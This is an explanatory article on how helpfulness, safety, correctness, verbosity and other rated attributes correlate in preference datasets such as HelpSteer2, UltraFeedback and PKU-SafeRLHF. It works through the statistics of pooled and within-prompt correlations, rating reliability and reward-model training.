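# How helpfulness, safety, verbosity and other rated attributes correlate in preference data

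## What multi-attribute ratings are and what their correlations measure

A multi-attribute rating is a set of scores for one piece of text, one for each quality, or attribute, that the rater considers. In the data that developers use to train language models, the text is a response to a user's prompt, and the attributes include helpfulness, correctness, coherence, safety and verbosity. Safety, which some datasets call harmlessness, is the rater's judgement of how harmless a response is. Verbosity is the rater's judgement of how much detail a response gives. It differs from length, which is a count of characters, words or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

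When a dataset has several scores for each response, the correlations between them can inform training. If safer responses tend to be less helpful, a developer who trains a model to be safer should expect it to lose some helpfulness. If safety and helpfulness are independent, the developer should expect no such loss. If both depend on a third attribute, such as length, we may learn little about either from their correlation. Most datasets with separate ratings date from 2023 and 2024, so their correlations describe the responses and raters of those years and may not hold for present-day assistants.

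### From overall preferences to separate attributes

The usual raw material for training an assistant on human judgement is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give each response a score, and the developer then trains the assistant to write responses that score highly. In the standard version, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

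$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Raters can also give each response an absolute rating on its own, for instance a number from 0 to 4. This takes fewer judgments when there are many responses per prompt, because four responses make six pairs but need only four ratings. A reward model can learn to predict such ratings directly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, built one by giving a language model an extra layer with five outputs, called reward heads, one for each attribute.

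Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected separate ratings in *HELPSTEER* because an overall preference label doesn't show why the rater chose a response. Raters often prefer longer responses, perhaps because these contain more relevant information, and a model trained only on the overall choice can learn to favor length itself. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, split "quality" into four narrower questions to make the rater's task less ambiguous. A reward model trained on the four scores predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time, averaged over four other datasets, against 69.9% for one trained on a single overall score. Most of that gap came from one of the four datasets. It may not be due to the split at all, since the rater saw all the responses together when giving the narrower scores and one at a time when giving the overall score, a difference that Cui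 and colleagues point out.

The case for separate ratings is stronger for safety. When a prompt asks for help with a crime, a rater who must pick one better response has to decide implicitly how much helpfulness to give up for safety. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) therefore had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately on the same pairs. When they fine-tuned a small model, Alpaca2, on the separate labels, it beat its starting version on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons, compared with 88.6% when they used a single combined label. The training method also changed, so the gain can't be attributed to the labels alone.

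### Which datasets rate what

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each one, out of a pool of 227 people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, a collection of live conversations between 1,500 participants and 21 language models.

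| Dataset | Attributes | Form of the judgement | Who rates | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | score from 0 to 4 | about 200 US contractors, one per response | none |
| HelpSteer2 | the same five | score from 0 to 4 | about 1,000 US annotators, at least three per response | none (annotators only flag unsafe content) |
| UltraFeedback | instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | score from 1 to 5 | GPT-4, a language model | none |
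| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness, harmlessness | a preference on each attribute, plus harm labels per response | 28 annotators, jointly with AI | yes |
| MultiPref | helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness | a preference on each attribute | four people per pair | yes |
| PRISM | fluency, factuality, helpfulness, safety, creativity, diversity, values | position on a slider | 1,500 participants | yes, for one model per conversation |

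The last column shows the limits of what each dataset can be used to test. HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback have no safety rating, so they cannot be used to test safety against helpfulness directly, though people often cite them in discussions of trade-offs. Cui and colleagues state that they deliberately added no safety-oriented conversations to UltraFeedback. Truthfulness and honesty ratings cannot replace a safety rating, because accurate instructions for a burglary are truthful but still harmful. These datasets can be used to measure how helpfulness correlates with correctness, coherence or verbosity.

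PRISM includes safety ratings, but participants rate separate attributes only for the model they liked best in the opening turn. The other responses get only an overall score, so attribute ratings can't be compared across responses to the same prompt. That leaves PKU-SafeRLHF and MultiPref, where people judged both helpfulness and harmlessness on the same pair of responses. The supply of human attribute ratings may not grow quickly, since annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor to HelpSteer2, gave overall preference scores.

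### The claim that helpfulness and harmlessness oppose each other

The idea that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict owes much to work at Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described them as "partially anti-correlated objectives".

Bai and colleagues drew their evidence from two separate collections of preference pairs. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues then trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other, so the helpfulness-only model usually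 gave the higher score to the response that crowdworkers had found more harmful.

The result is plausible, because if someone asks for a plan to rob a bank, the plan is the response that looks most helpful. But it relies on a model's predictions of helpfulness for prompts where nobody had rated helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the two attributes on different prompts, so the data can't show how the two ratings correlate for the same response.

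The two collections differ in topic as well as in the question put to raters. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the public version and found almost no overlap between the helpful part, where conversations revolve around things like cooking, history and holidays, and the harmless part, where they revolve around digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. They also read about 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to answer sensibly, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. A reward model trained on such pairs learns in part to favour broken answers. Some of the opposition in the 2022 experiment may therefore come from weak responses,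 though the audit did not rerun the experiment to measure how much.

Other results from Bai and colleagues are evidence against a fixed opposition between helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data did well on each, and larger models handled the mixture better. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, the smallest model (13 million parameters) lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest (52 billion) lost 1.5%. They suggest that the model first identifies the kind of prompt and then scores the response accordingly. If so, the relation between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on the prompt, and a single correlation over all prompts could be misleading.

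### Pearson, Spearman and partial correlation

Most of the figures in this literature are Pearson correlations. For $n$ responses with ratings $x_i$ and $y_i$ on two attributes, and means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation between two ratings runs from −1, where the plotted points lie on a falling straight line, through 0, where there is no linear relation, to +1, where they lie on a rising straight line. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one rating that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, which is 16% for a correlation of 0.40.

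Pearson's formula treats the step from 0 to 1 on a rating scale as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which raters may not intend. The Spearman correlation avoids the assumption by using order alone. With $R(x_i)$ for the rank of response $i$ on attribute $x$, it is the Pearson correlation of the ranks:

$$\rho_{xy} = r_{R(x)\,R(y)}$$

Ties are common on a five-point scale, and tied responses share the average of the ranks they would occupy.

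A partial correlation estimates what remains between two attributes after removing the linear influence of a third quantity $z$, such as length:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that helpfulness and safety correlate at 0.30 and that each correlates with length at 0.50. The partial correlation between helpfulness and safety, controlling for length, is then 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07, so length accounts for nearly all of the original correlation. Confounding can also hide a relation. If helpfulness and safety correlate at 0 while length correlates at +0.50 with helpfulness and −0.50 with safety, the partial correlation is +0.33.

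Controlling for length can be a mistake, though. A longer answer may be more helpful because it includes a step that a shorter one leaves out, and controlling for length then removes some of that difference in helpfulness.

### Agreement and conflict between preference labels

PKU-SafeRLHF and MultiPref hold preferences, so the natural measure there is the conflict rate: the share of preference pairs in which two attributes favour different responses. Write $d^x_p$ for the difference between the two responses in pair $p$ on attribute $x$, or for the direction of the preference where there are no scores. Over $n$ pairs the conflict rate is

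$$c = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,p : d^x_p\, d^y_p < 0\,\}$$

Published rates may not be comparable, because some analysts exclude ties from $n$ and others include them. The rates also depend on the number of attributes. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts a MultiPref comparison as a conflict when any of its three attributes favours one response and another favours the other. Such conflicts occur at least as often as conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness alone.

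A conflict rate converts into a correlation if there are no ties and the order of the responses is random. Code each label as +1 if it favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second. Random order makes +1 and −1 equally likely, so each label has mean 0 and variance 1, and Pearson's formula reduces to the average product of the two labels. The product is +1 when the labels agree and −1 when they disagree. If they agree in a share $a$ of pairs,

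$$r = a \cdot (+1) + (1 - a) \cdot (-1) = 2a - 1$$

Since $a = 1 - c$, the correlation also equals $1 - 2c$. Agreement of 50% is a correlation of zero, and agreement of 70% is a correlation of only 0.40. The responses within each pair must be in random order. If a file always lists the more helpful response first, the helpfulness label never varies and the correlation is undefined.

Labels also discard the size of each difference. If the underlying differences follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, 70% agreement between labels, or a label correlation of 0.40, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 between the differences. A correlation of 0.40 from labels therefore doesn't indicate the same strength of relation as 0.40 from five-point ratings.

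### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

A pooled correlation takes all responses to all prompts together. A within-prompt correlation uses only differences among responses to the same prompt. For pairs, it is

$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_p d^x_p\, d^y_p}{\sqrt{\sum_p (d^x_p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p (d^y_p)^2}}$$

There is no mean to subtract, because which response comes first is arbitrary. The two measures can have opposite signs, as four invented responses show:

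| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | A | 2 | 0 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 | 1 |
| Benign | C | 4 | 3 |
| Benign | D | 3 | 4 |

On both prompts, the more helpful response scores 1 point higher on helpfulness and 1 point lower on safety, so the within-prompt correlation is −1 and the conflict rate is 100%. (Two points always give a correlation of plus or minus one, so only the sign is informative here.) Across all four responses, mean helpfulness is 2.5 and mean safety is 2. The products of the deviations from these means add up to 5, and the squared deviations add up to 5 for helpfulness and 10 for safety. The pooled correlation is therefore $5/\sqrt{50}$, or about +0.71.

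Both figures are correct. The pooled figure reflects that the benign prompt drew responses that were both more helpful and safer. The within-prompt figure shows what happens to safety when someone picks the more helpful of two responses to the same prompt, which is much closer to the choice a developer faces in training. A positive pooled correlation therefore does not rule out a trade-off between helpfulness and safety within a prompt.

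The distinction between pooled and within-prompt correlations is even sharper for Bradley–Terry reward models. Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer2 paper that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to all of a model's scores changes none of its predicted preferences. The training data therefore don't determine the average score for each prompt. If one such model scores helpfulness and another scores safety, a different choice of those averages could make their pooled correlation positive or negative without changing any prediction or their within-prompt correlation.

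### What weakens or inflates a correlation

A correlation weakens when one of the ratings hardly varies in the sample, an effect called range restriction. In HelpSteer2, most responses scored near the top for coherence, and Wang and colleagues offer this as the reason coherence predicted helpfulness less well than it had in HelpSteer. Attribute ratings in PRISM also bunch towards the upper end of the slider. Range restriction is especially likely to affect safety ratings. If nearly every response to everyday prompts is harmless, a correlation near zero may only mean that the sample contained few unsafe responses.

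Unreliable ratings also pull correlations towards zero. If the reliability of a rating, $q$, is the correlation between two independent attempts at it, and the errors in the two attributes are unrelated, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{q_x\, q_y}$$

Reliability in this field is often modest. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators clearly favoured different responses on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In Bai and colleagues' project, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of labels, which converts to a correlation of 0.26. At that reliability, even two identical attributes would correlate at only about 0.26 if different people rated each.

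The halo effect raises the correlations between attributes. A rater forms a general impression of a response and lets it influence every score, so a response the rater likes scores well on everything. HelpSteer's ratings were very open to this effect because one annotator supplied all five scores for a response. The effect can also hide a real conflict between helpfulness and safety if raters who like a helpful answer overlook the harm in it.

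MultiPref allows a rough check, because four people judged each pair. Pan and colleagues predicted that an evaluator would prefer a response overall if it was judged better on at least one attribute and worse on none. Across 2,707 comparisons, the prediction was wrong in 0.6% of cases when they used the evaluator's own attribute judgements and in 28.8% when they used the average of the other three people's. Averaging was not the cause, since using just one other person's judgements did about as badly in a follow-up test. A halo would produce this pattern, but so would honest differences of opinion about what is helpful or harmful, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Correlating one person's helpfulness ratings with another person's safety ratings removes the halo of any single rater, but noise in both people's ratings weakens the correlation.

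## Human ratings in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

NVIDIA built HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 with the annotation firm Scale AI. Both use the same five attributes and rating scale, but their prompts, models and rating processes differ. Comparing them therefore gives some idea of how much the correlations between attributes depend on the sample and the raters.

### How the two collections differ

For HelpSteer, NVIDIA used 10,459 prompts. Scale AI wrote about half of them, and the rest came from templates. Many contained a long text to summarise, rewrite or search for an answer, so the prompts averaged about 2,500 characters. One 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each prompt, and one annotator scored each response without comparing it with the others. After quality checks, 37,120 responses remained.

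Most of HelpSteer2's 10,681 prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The prompts average about 700 characters. Each has two responses from different sources, for a total of 21,362. Most of the responses came from models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters, and people wrote about 6%. The responses average about 1,500 characters, three times the average in HelpSteer.

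In HelpSteer2, two more annotators rated a response when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed most and averaged them to score each response. Scale AI removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. A last filter dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators still differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Together, these steps removed about half of the annotations collected.

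Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting makes a four-point gap count far more than a one-point gap. Kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465, rose to 0.706 after clearer instructions and quality control, and reached 0.791 after the last filter. Kappa for coherence rose from 0.169 to 0.428. Some of this improvement is probably real, since NVIDIA and Scale AI settled questions such as whether to consider earlier turns of the conversation when rating coherence. But leaving out the people who disagree also raises agreement automatically, so HelpSteer2's figures describe responses on which annotators could more or less agree.

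### Correlations with helpfulness

The correlations below are pooled, and the standard deviations show how widely each score varied.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation, HelpSteer | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 | Final kappa, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.979 | 1.270 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 1.269 | 0.793 |
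| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.821 | 0.699 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.929 | 0.757 | 0.548 |
| Character count | 0.195 | 0.085 | 427 | 1,066 | not applicable |

Correctness is the strongest predictor of helpfulness in both datasets. In HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues found that the other four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so coherence, complexity and verbosity add only about 0.3 percentage points. All four contributions were statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even a trivial contribution can be.

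In HelpSteer, coherence has a correlation of 0.635 with helpfulness, but it adds almost nothing to predicting helpfulness once correctness is known. Annotators tended to score incoherent responses as incorrect too.

Wang and colleagues explain each change between the datasets. They say coherence scores bunched near the top of the scale and no longer separated good responses from bad ones, so factual accuracy mattered more and the correlation for correctness rose. They attribute the weaker correlations for complexity and verbosity to annotators being less influenced by these qualities. The published figures are enough for a rough test of these explanations, but the calculations below are not in the HelpSteer papers.

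### Does a narrower range explain the drop for coherence?

Average coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, and its standard deviation fell from 0.770 to 0.649. A standard formula for range restriction predicts the effect of such a narrowing on a correlation $r$. If $u$ is the new standard deviation divided by the old one,

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Here $u$ is 0.843 and $r$ is 0.635, so the predicted correlation is about 0.57, compared with an observed 0.498. By this calculation, the narrower range explains 0.065 of the 0.137 drop, or roughly half.

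The formula assumes that helpfulness rises with coherence along the same straight line in both datasets, with the same scatter around it. Neither assumption holds well. One extra point of coherence went with 0.81 extra points of helpfulness in HelpSteer and 0.97 in HelpSteer2, so a point of coherence didn't matter less to annotators in HelpSteer2. But the standard deviation of helpfulness around the line grew from 0.76 to 1.10, presumably because the HelpSteer2 responses came from models of very different strength and differed in many other ways. That extra scatter is more than enough to account for the other half of the drop.

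The spread of coherence scores may be narrower in HelpSteer2 because each score is an average of three annotations, whereas the formula attributes the narrowing to the responses themselves. With a kappa of 0.428, averaging three annotations should shrink the standard deviation by about 21%. The standard deviation of 0.649 therefore implies one of about 0.83 for the individual coherence scores, which is wider than in HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues' explanation is reasonable, since most scores do sit near the top of the scale, but the narrower spread in the table is weak evidence for it.

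A weaker halo effect may also have reduced the correlation. In HelpSteer2, the general impressions of three annotators partly cancel out, which would lower the correlation even if the responses had not changed.

### Correctness and helpfulness are almost the same rating

The correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness is so high that it is worth asking whether annotators distinguished between them at all. To correct the figure for unreliable ratings, suppose that kappa measures the reliability $q$ of one annotator. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of three:

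$$q_3 = \frac{3q}{1 + 2q}$$

This raises 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.793 for correctness to about 0.92 each. Dividing 0.943 by $\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.92}$ gives 1.03, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

The most likely problem is the assumption that errors in the two ratings are unrelated. The same person scores both, so an annotator who misses a factual mistake will probably score the response too high on both correctness and helpfulness. The errors are then correlated, and the correction overestimates the correlation between the attributes. Accounting for filtering makes the overestimate larger. Because the companies discarded annotations that disagreed, the final kappas probably overstate a typical annotator's reliability, and a lower reliability raises the corrected correlation further. With the kappas from before the last filter, 0.706 and 0.715, the corrected correlation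 is 1.07.

It is possible to put limits on how much shared errors matter. Let $t$ be the correlation between the two attributes without individual error and $e$ the correlation between the errors. Then, approximately,

$$0.943 = 0.920\,t + 0.080\,e$$

Since $t$ cannot exceed 1, $e$ must be at least 0.29. And since $e$ cannot exceed 1 either, $t$ must be at least 0.94. Even if each annotator's errors on the two attributes were identical, then, the attributes themselves would be almost indistinguishable. An individual halo can't be the main reason. (An impression that all three annotators share, such as a liking for a confident tone, would not count as error here and could still be at work.)

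A simpler reason is that the guidelines' definitions of helpfulness and correctness overlap. Helpfulness is the "overall quality rating". Correctness covers completeness as well as factual accuracy, and a response earns the top score only if it does everything the prompt requires. A response that fails to attempt the task scores 0 on correctness even if it contains no false statement. For many prompts, both attributes mainly measure whether the response did what the user wanted.

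The correlation between helpfulness and correctness rose from 0.853 in HelpSteer to 0.943 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues may be right that accuracy mattered more once coherence stopped varying, but there are two other possible statistical explanations. Correctness scores varied more in HelpSteer2, and the range formula, which also applies when the range widens, predicts a correlation of about 0.90 from that alone. Averaging three annotators' scores may explain the rest. If the errors in the two attributes' scores correlate at only 0.29, a single annotator in HelpSteer2 would have produced a correlation of about 0.85, the same as in HelpSteer, and averaging would account for the whole rise. If the errors correlate strongly, averaging accounts for none of it. Correlating one annotator's helpfulness scores with another's correctness scores would settle the question.

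Training experiments give some reason not to treat helpfulness and correctness as interchangeable. Wang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer to write responses matching target scores for each attribute, then repeated the training with one attribute removed. Removing correctness lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness judged by GPT-4, from 7.54 to 6.92. Removing helpfulness lowered it only to 7.17 and slightly raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, from 56.1% to 57.5%. These differences are small, and it is unclear how much they would vary between training runs.

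The results for HelpSteer2 are more puzzling. When Wang and colleagues trained a model directly on pairs with the more helpful response marked as better, its TruthfulQA score rose from 60.3% to 63.2%. They attribute the gain to the 0.943 correlation between helpfulness and correctness, which makes choosing the more helpful response nearly the same as choosing the more correct one. But when they used reinforcement learning to maximise a weighted sum of predicted helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the score fell to 56.3%, even though this method rewarded correctness explicitly. They suspect that HelpSteer2 had too few multiple-choice questions to prevent the drop. The correlation was also measured only on responses that annotators rated, and it may not hold for the different responses a model can learn to produce during training.

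### Ratings and direct preferences

The annotators who scored the responses in HelpSteer2 also compared them, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released these comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After scoring both responses to a prompt, annotators chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded the result, so a final preference of zero means the annotators disagreed about which response was better.

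The final preference correlated at 0.902 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. Unlike the pooled correlations above, this figure in effect compares responses to the same prompt. It is strong evidence that helpfulness in HelpSteer2 means overall preference, but it is probably somewhat inflated, because people who have just scored one response higher will tend to prefer it to be consistent.

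Helpfulness ratings don't always match overall preferences. The two responses tied on helpfulness in about 27% of pairs, but annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of those ties, or about 12% of all pairs. In 7.4% of pairs, helpfulness differed by at least one point but annotators had no overall preference. Strong preferences matched the ratings much more closely, with 93.4% of them accompanied by a helpfulness gap of 3 or 4 points.

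Annotators also explained their choices in writing, and their explanations give some idea of the attributes they had in mind. Wang and colleagues took one explanation for each of 6,618 pairs and used a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, to identify the attributes mentioned in each. They also counted keywords typical of each attribute, such as "accurate" for correctness or "concise" for verbosity.

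| Attribute | Explanations that discuss it, according to the language model | Explanations with a typical keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% | 11.0% |
| Correctness | 61.4% | 12.9% |
| Coherence | 30.3% | 3.5% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% | 4.0% |
| Complexity | 8.0% | 0.6% |

The two methods give very different levels but nearly the same order. The order roughly matches the correlations, except that verbosity comes up much more often than expected from its correlation of 0.060 with helpfulness.

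However, the guidelines for comparing responses influenced these explanations. Annotators had to prioritise instruction-following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. They also had to penalise unnecessary verbosity and choose the shorter response when everything else was equal. Wang and colleagues note that annotators rarely mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour (5.9% of explanations) and take this as a sign that the guidance worked. It also means the preferences might look different with other instructions.

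### Verbosity and length

The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.256 in HelpSteer to 0.060 in HelpSteer2, the largest drop in the table. The drop remains after correcting for either the narrower spread of verbosity scores or the unreliability of the ratings. The narrower spread alone would lower the correlation only to about 0.21. With a kappa of 0.548, the average of three verbosity ratings has a reliability of about 0.78, and correcting for this raises the HelpSteer2 correlation only to 0.07. If a halo effect links the errors in the two ratings, the true correlation could be even closer to zero.

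The relation between verbosity and helpfulness seems to have weakened. An extra point of verbosity went with 0.27 extra points of helpfulness in HelpSteer and 0.10 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues think the HelpSteer2 annotators were less swayed by wordiness, and regard this as good for training because a reward model won't learn to favour padding. The same annotators also compared responses, and the instruction to penalise needless verbosity in those comparisons may well have affected their scores. But the responses were also more verbose in HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer the average verbosity score was 1.53, between "pretty short" and "average length", and the responses were short enough for extra detail to be useful. In HelpSteer2 the average was 2.00, or "average length", which the guidelines describe as adequate for a full response.

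When responses cluster around the right amount of detail, both brevity and wordiness can make them worse. Helpfulness then rises and falls as verbosity increases, so the linear correlation between them can be close to zero even though verbosity matters to annotators. The annotators' written explanations fit this reading, since about a quarter of them discuss verbosity, and the keywords that Wang and colleagues found include "concise" and "succinct" as well as "detailed" and "thorough". This remains a guess because Wang and colleagues did not publish how often annotators praised detail and how often they praised brevity.

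Annotators scored verbosity relative to the prompt, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" alone is succinct, while "yes" followed by a restatement of the question and an explanation is verbose. Still, length shows much the same pattern as verbosity. An extra 100 characters went with about 0.045 extra points of helpfulness in HelpSteer and 0.010 in HelpSteer2. Some weakening of this link is expected, since 100 characters is a fifth of the average response in HelpSteer and only a fifteenth in HelpSteer2.

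These are weak associations, but they do not mean that a reward model can ignore verbosity. Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict all five attributes, starting from the language model Llama 3 70B, and searched for the weighted sum of its scores that did best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts with one better and one worse response each. The best weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.80 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.40 for verbosity. Verbosity got a negative weight although its correlation with helpfulness is slightly positive. There is no contradiction, because the weight applies once the other four scores are fixed: of two responses that are equally helpful, correct, coherent and complex, the combined score favours the less wordy one. It would be unwise to read much into the exact numbers, as Wang and colleagues chose the weights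 on the same benchmark that they used to report performance. For their larger reward model, using helpfulness alone cost only 1.0% on the benchmark, which is what one would expect if helpfulness already contains most of what annotators cared about. (ArmoRM, a later reward model, also draws on HelpSteer's verbosity ratings.)

### What removing unsafe content did to the sample

HelpSteer2's annotators judged safety, but their judgements can't be correlated with anything in the published data. Under the full guidelines, they gave each response a pass or fail on safety as a sixth rating. A response failed if it contained hate speech, violence, sexually explicit material or even one curse word, promoted illegal or harmful acts, or reinforced stereotypes. According to Wang and colleagues, the collection process then excluded unsafe content, so the final dataset has none in its prompts or responses.

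This is range restriction at its most extreme: if every remaining response passes, the correlation between safety and helpfulness is undefined.

Every prompt in the final dataset has both of its responses, so removing an unsafe response must have meant removing its partner as well. The data therefore exclude pairs in which one model complied with a dangerous request and the other refused, where helpfulness and safety might favour different responses. They also exclude pairs in which the unsafe response was the worse one. In an example from the guidelines, a response to a question about preventing and treating eczema blames the condition on a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance. It fails on safety and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness. Nobody has published how many of the excluded responses were harmful because they were useful and how many were simply bad,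 so it is unknown whether helpfulness and safety were positively or negatively correlated in the removed pairs.

One result suggests that helpfulness and safety may be positively related. RewardBench has a safety category, which tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a response that complies with an unsafe request. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained from Llama 3 70B on HelpSteer2 chose correctly 92.8% of the time, although the dataset contains no unsafe responses. The same language model scored 56.8% when trained on HelpSteer and 81.2% when trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Wang and colleagues had not expected this result and suggest that annotators may implicitly associate helpfulness with safety.

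Length is another possible explanation. Refusals tend to be short, and the combined score subtracts points for verbosity, so it may favour refusals partly for their brevity. In later work on preferences, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores alone, with no penalty for verbosity, and it still reached 94.6% on the safety category. This suggests that the penalty is not the full explanation. But they started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, so much of the preference for refusals could have come from that earlier training rather than from the annotators.

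## Ratings by language models in UltraFeedback and similar data

HelpSteer2's annotators gave helpfulness and correctness nearly the same scores. A language model might do better at telling attributes apart, because a developer can ask it about each one in a separate request, with nothing carried over from the others. It can also rate far more text. GPT-4 scored about twelve times as many responses for UltraFeedback as people scored for HelpSteer2.

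### How GPT-4 rated the responses

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including real conversations with ChatGPT and questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4. The models produced 255,864 responses in total.

UltraFeedback also gave the models instructions that favoured particular qualities. One instruction was to hedge with words like "perhaps" when unsure, or to admit not knowing. A response written this way may score well on honesty and poorly on helpfulness, so ratings of the four aspects probably diverge more in UltraFeedback than they would for ordinary responses.

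GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a short rationale for each score. Each aspect apparently had its own prompt, since the instruction-following template that Cui and colleagues published covers only that aspect. They put all four responses to a question in the same prompt to keep GPT-4's scoring consistent.

Prompting GPT-4 separately for each attribute doesn't guarantee that it judges each one separately. In one published example, where a user asks about the best time to take vitamin D supplements, GPT-4 gave the two shortest answers 3 and 4 for instruction-following and the two longer ones 5. It criticised the short answers for lacking detail, although the template's only criteria were whether a response achieves the goal of the task and respects any restrictions. Detail seems closer to helpfulness than to instruction-following.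 A single example can't show how common this was.

Cui and colleagues also compared GPT-4's overall preferences with those of three students on 400 pairs of responses, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. With ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4 judged overall quality about as well as another student would have. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 distinguished between the aspects as people would.

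Cui and colleagues published each model's average score on each of the four aspects, but no correlations between the aspects. The GPT models led on all four, and larger models generally beat smaller ones. When strong models do better at everything, the pooled correlations will be positive even if the aspects are only weakly related among responses to the same prompt.

### Conflicts between aspects

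Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, found that nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples contain a conflict, meaning that an aspect favours one response and the true overall preference favours the other. If the average of the four aspect scores decides the overall preference, a sample contains such a conflict exactly when two of its aspects favour different responses. This is because one aspect can go against the average only if another goes with it, and two aspects that favour different responses can't both agree with the average.

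The 30% seems to be the share of pairs in which at least one of the four aspects conflicts. A single aspect conflicts much less often. For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues paired the response with the highest average score with a random response to the same prompt. They labelled each of these 63,452 pairs by one randomly chosen aspect. They also built versions in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels conflicted with the overall preference. Their results for the main dataset and the 10% version are identical, so these are presumably the same data. If so, a randomly chosen aspect conflicts with the overall preference in about 10% of pairs.

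Zhang and colleagues attribute these conflicts mainly to faults in the data rather than real trade-offs between the aspects. They don't test this directly, but they show that the conflicts harm training. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on the pairs and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's, correcting for length. When the share of conflicting labels rose from 10% to 30%, this win rate fell from 21.1% to 16.4%.

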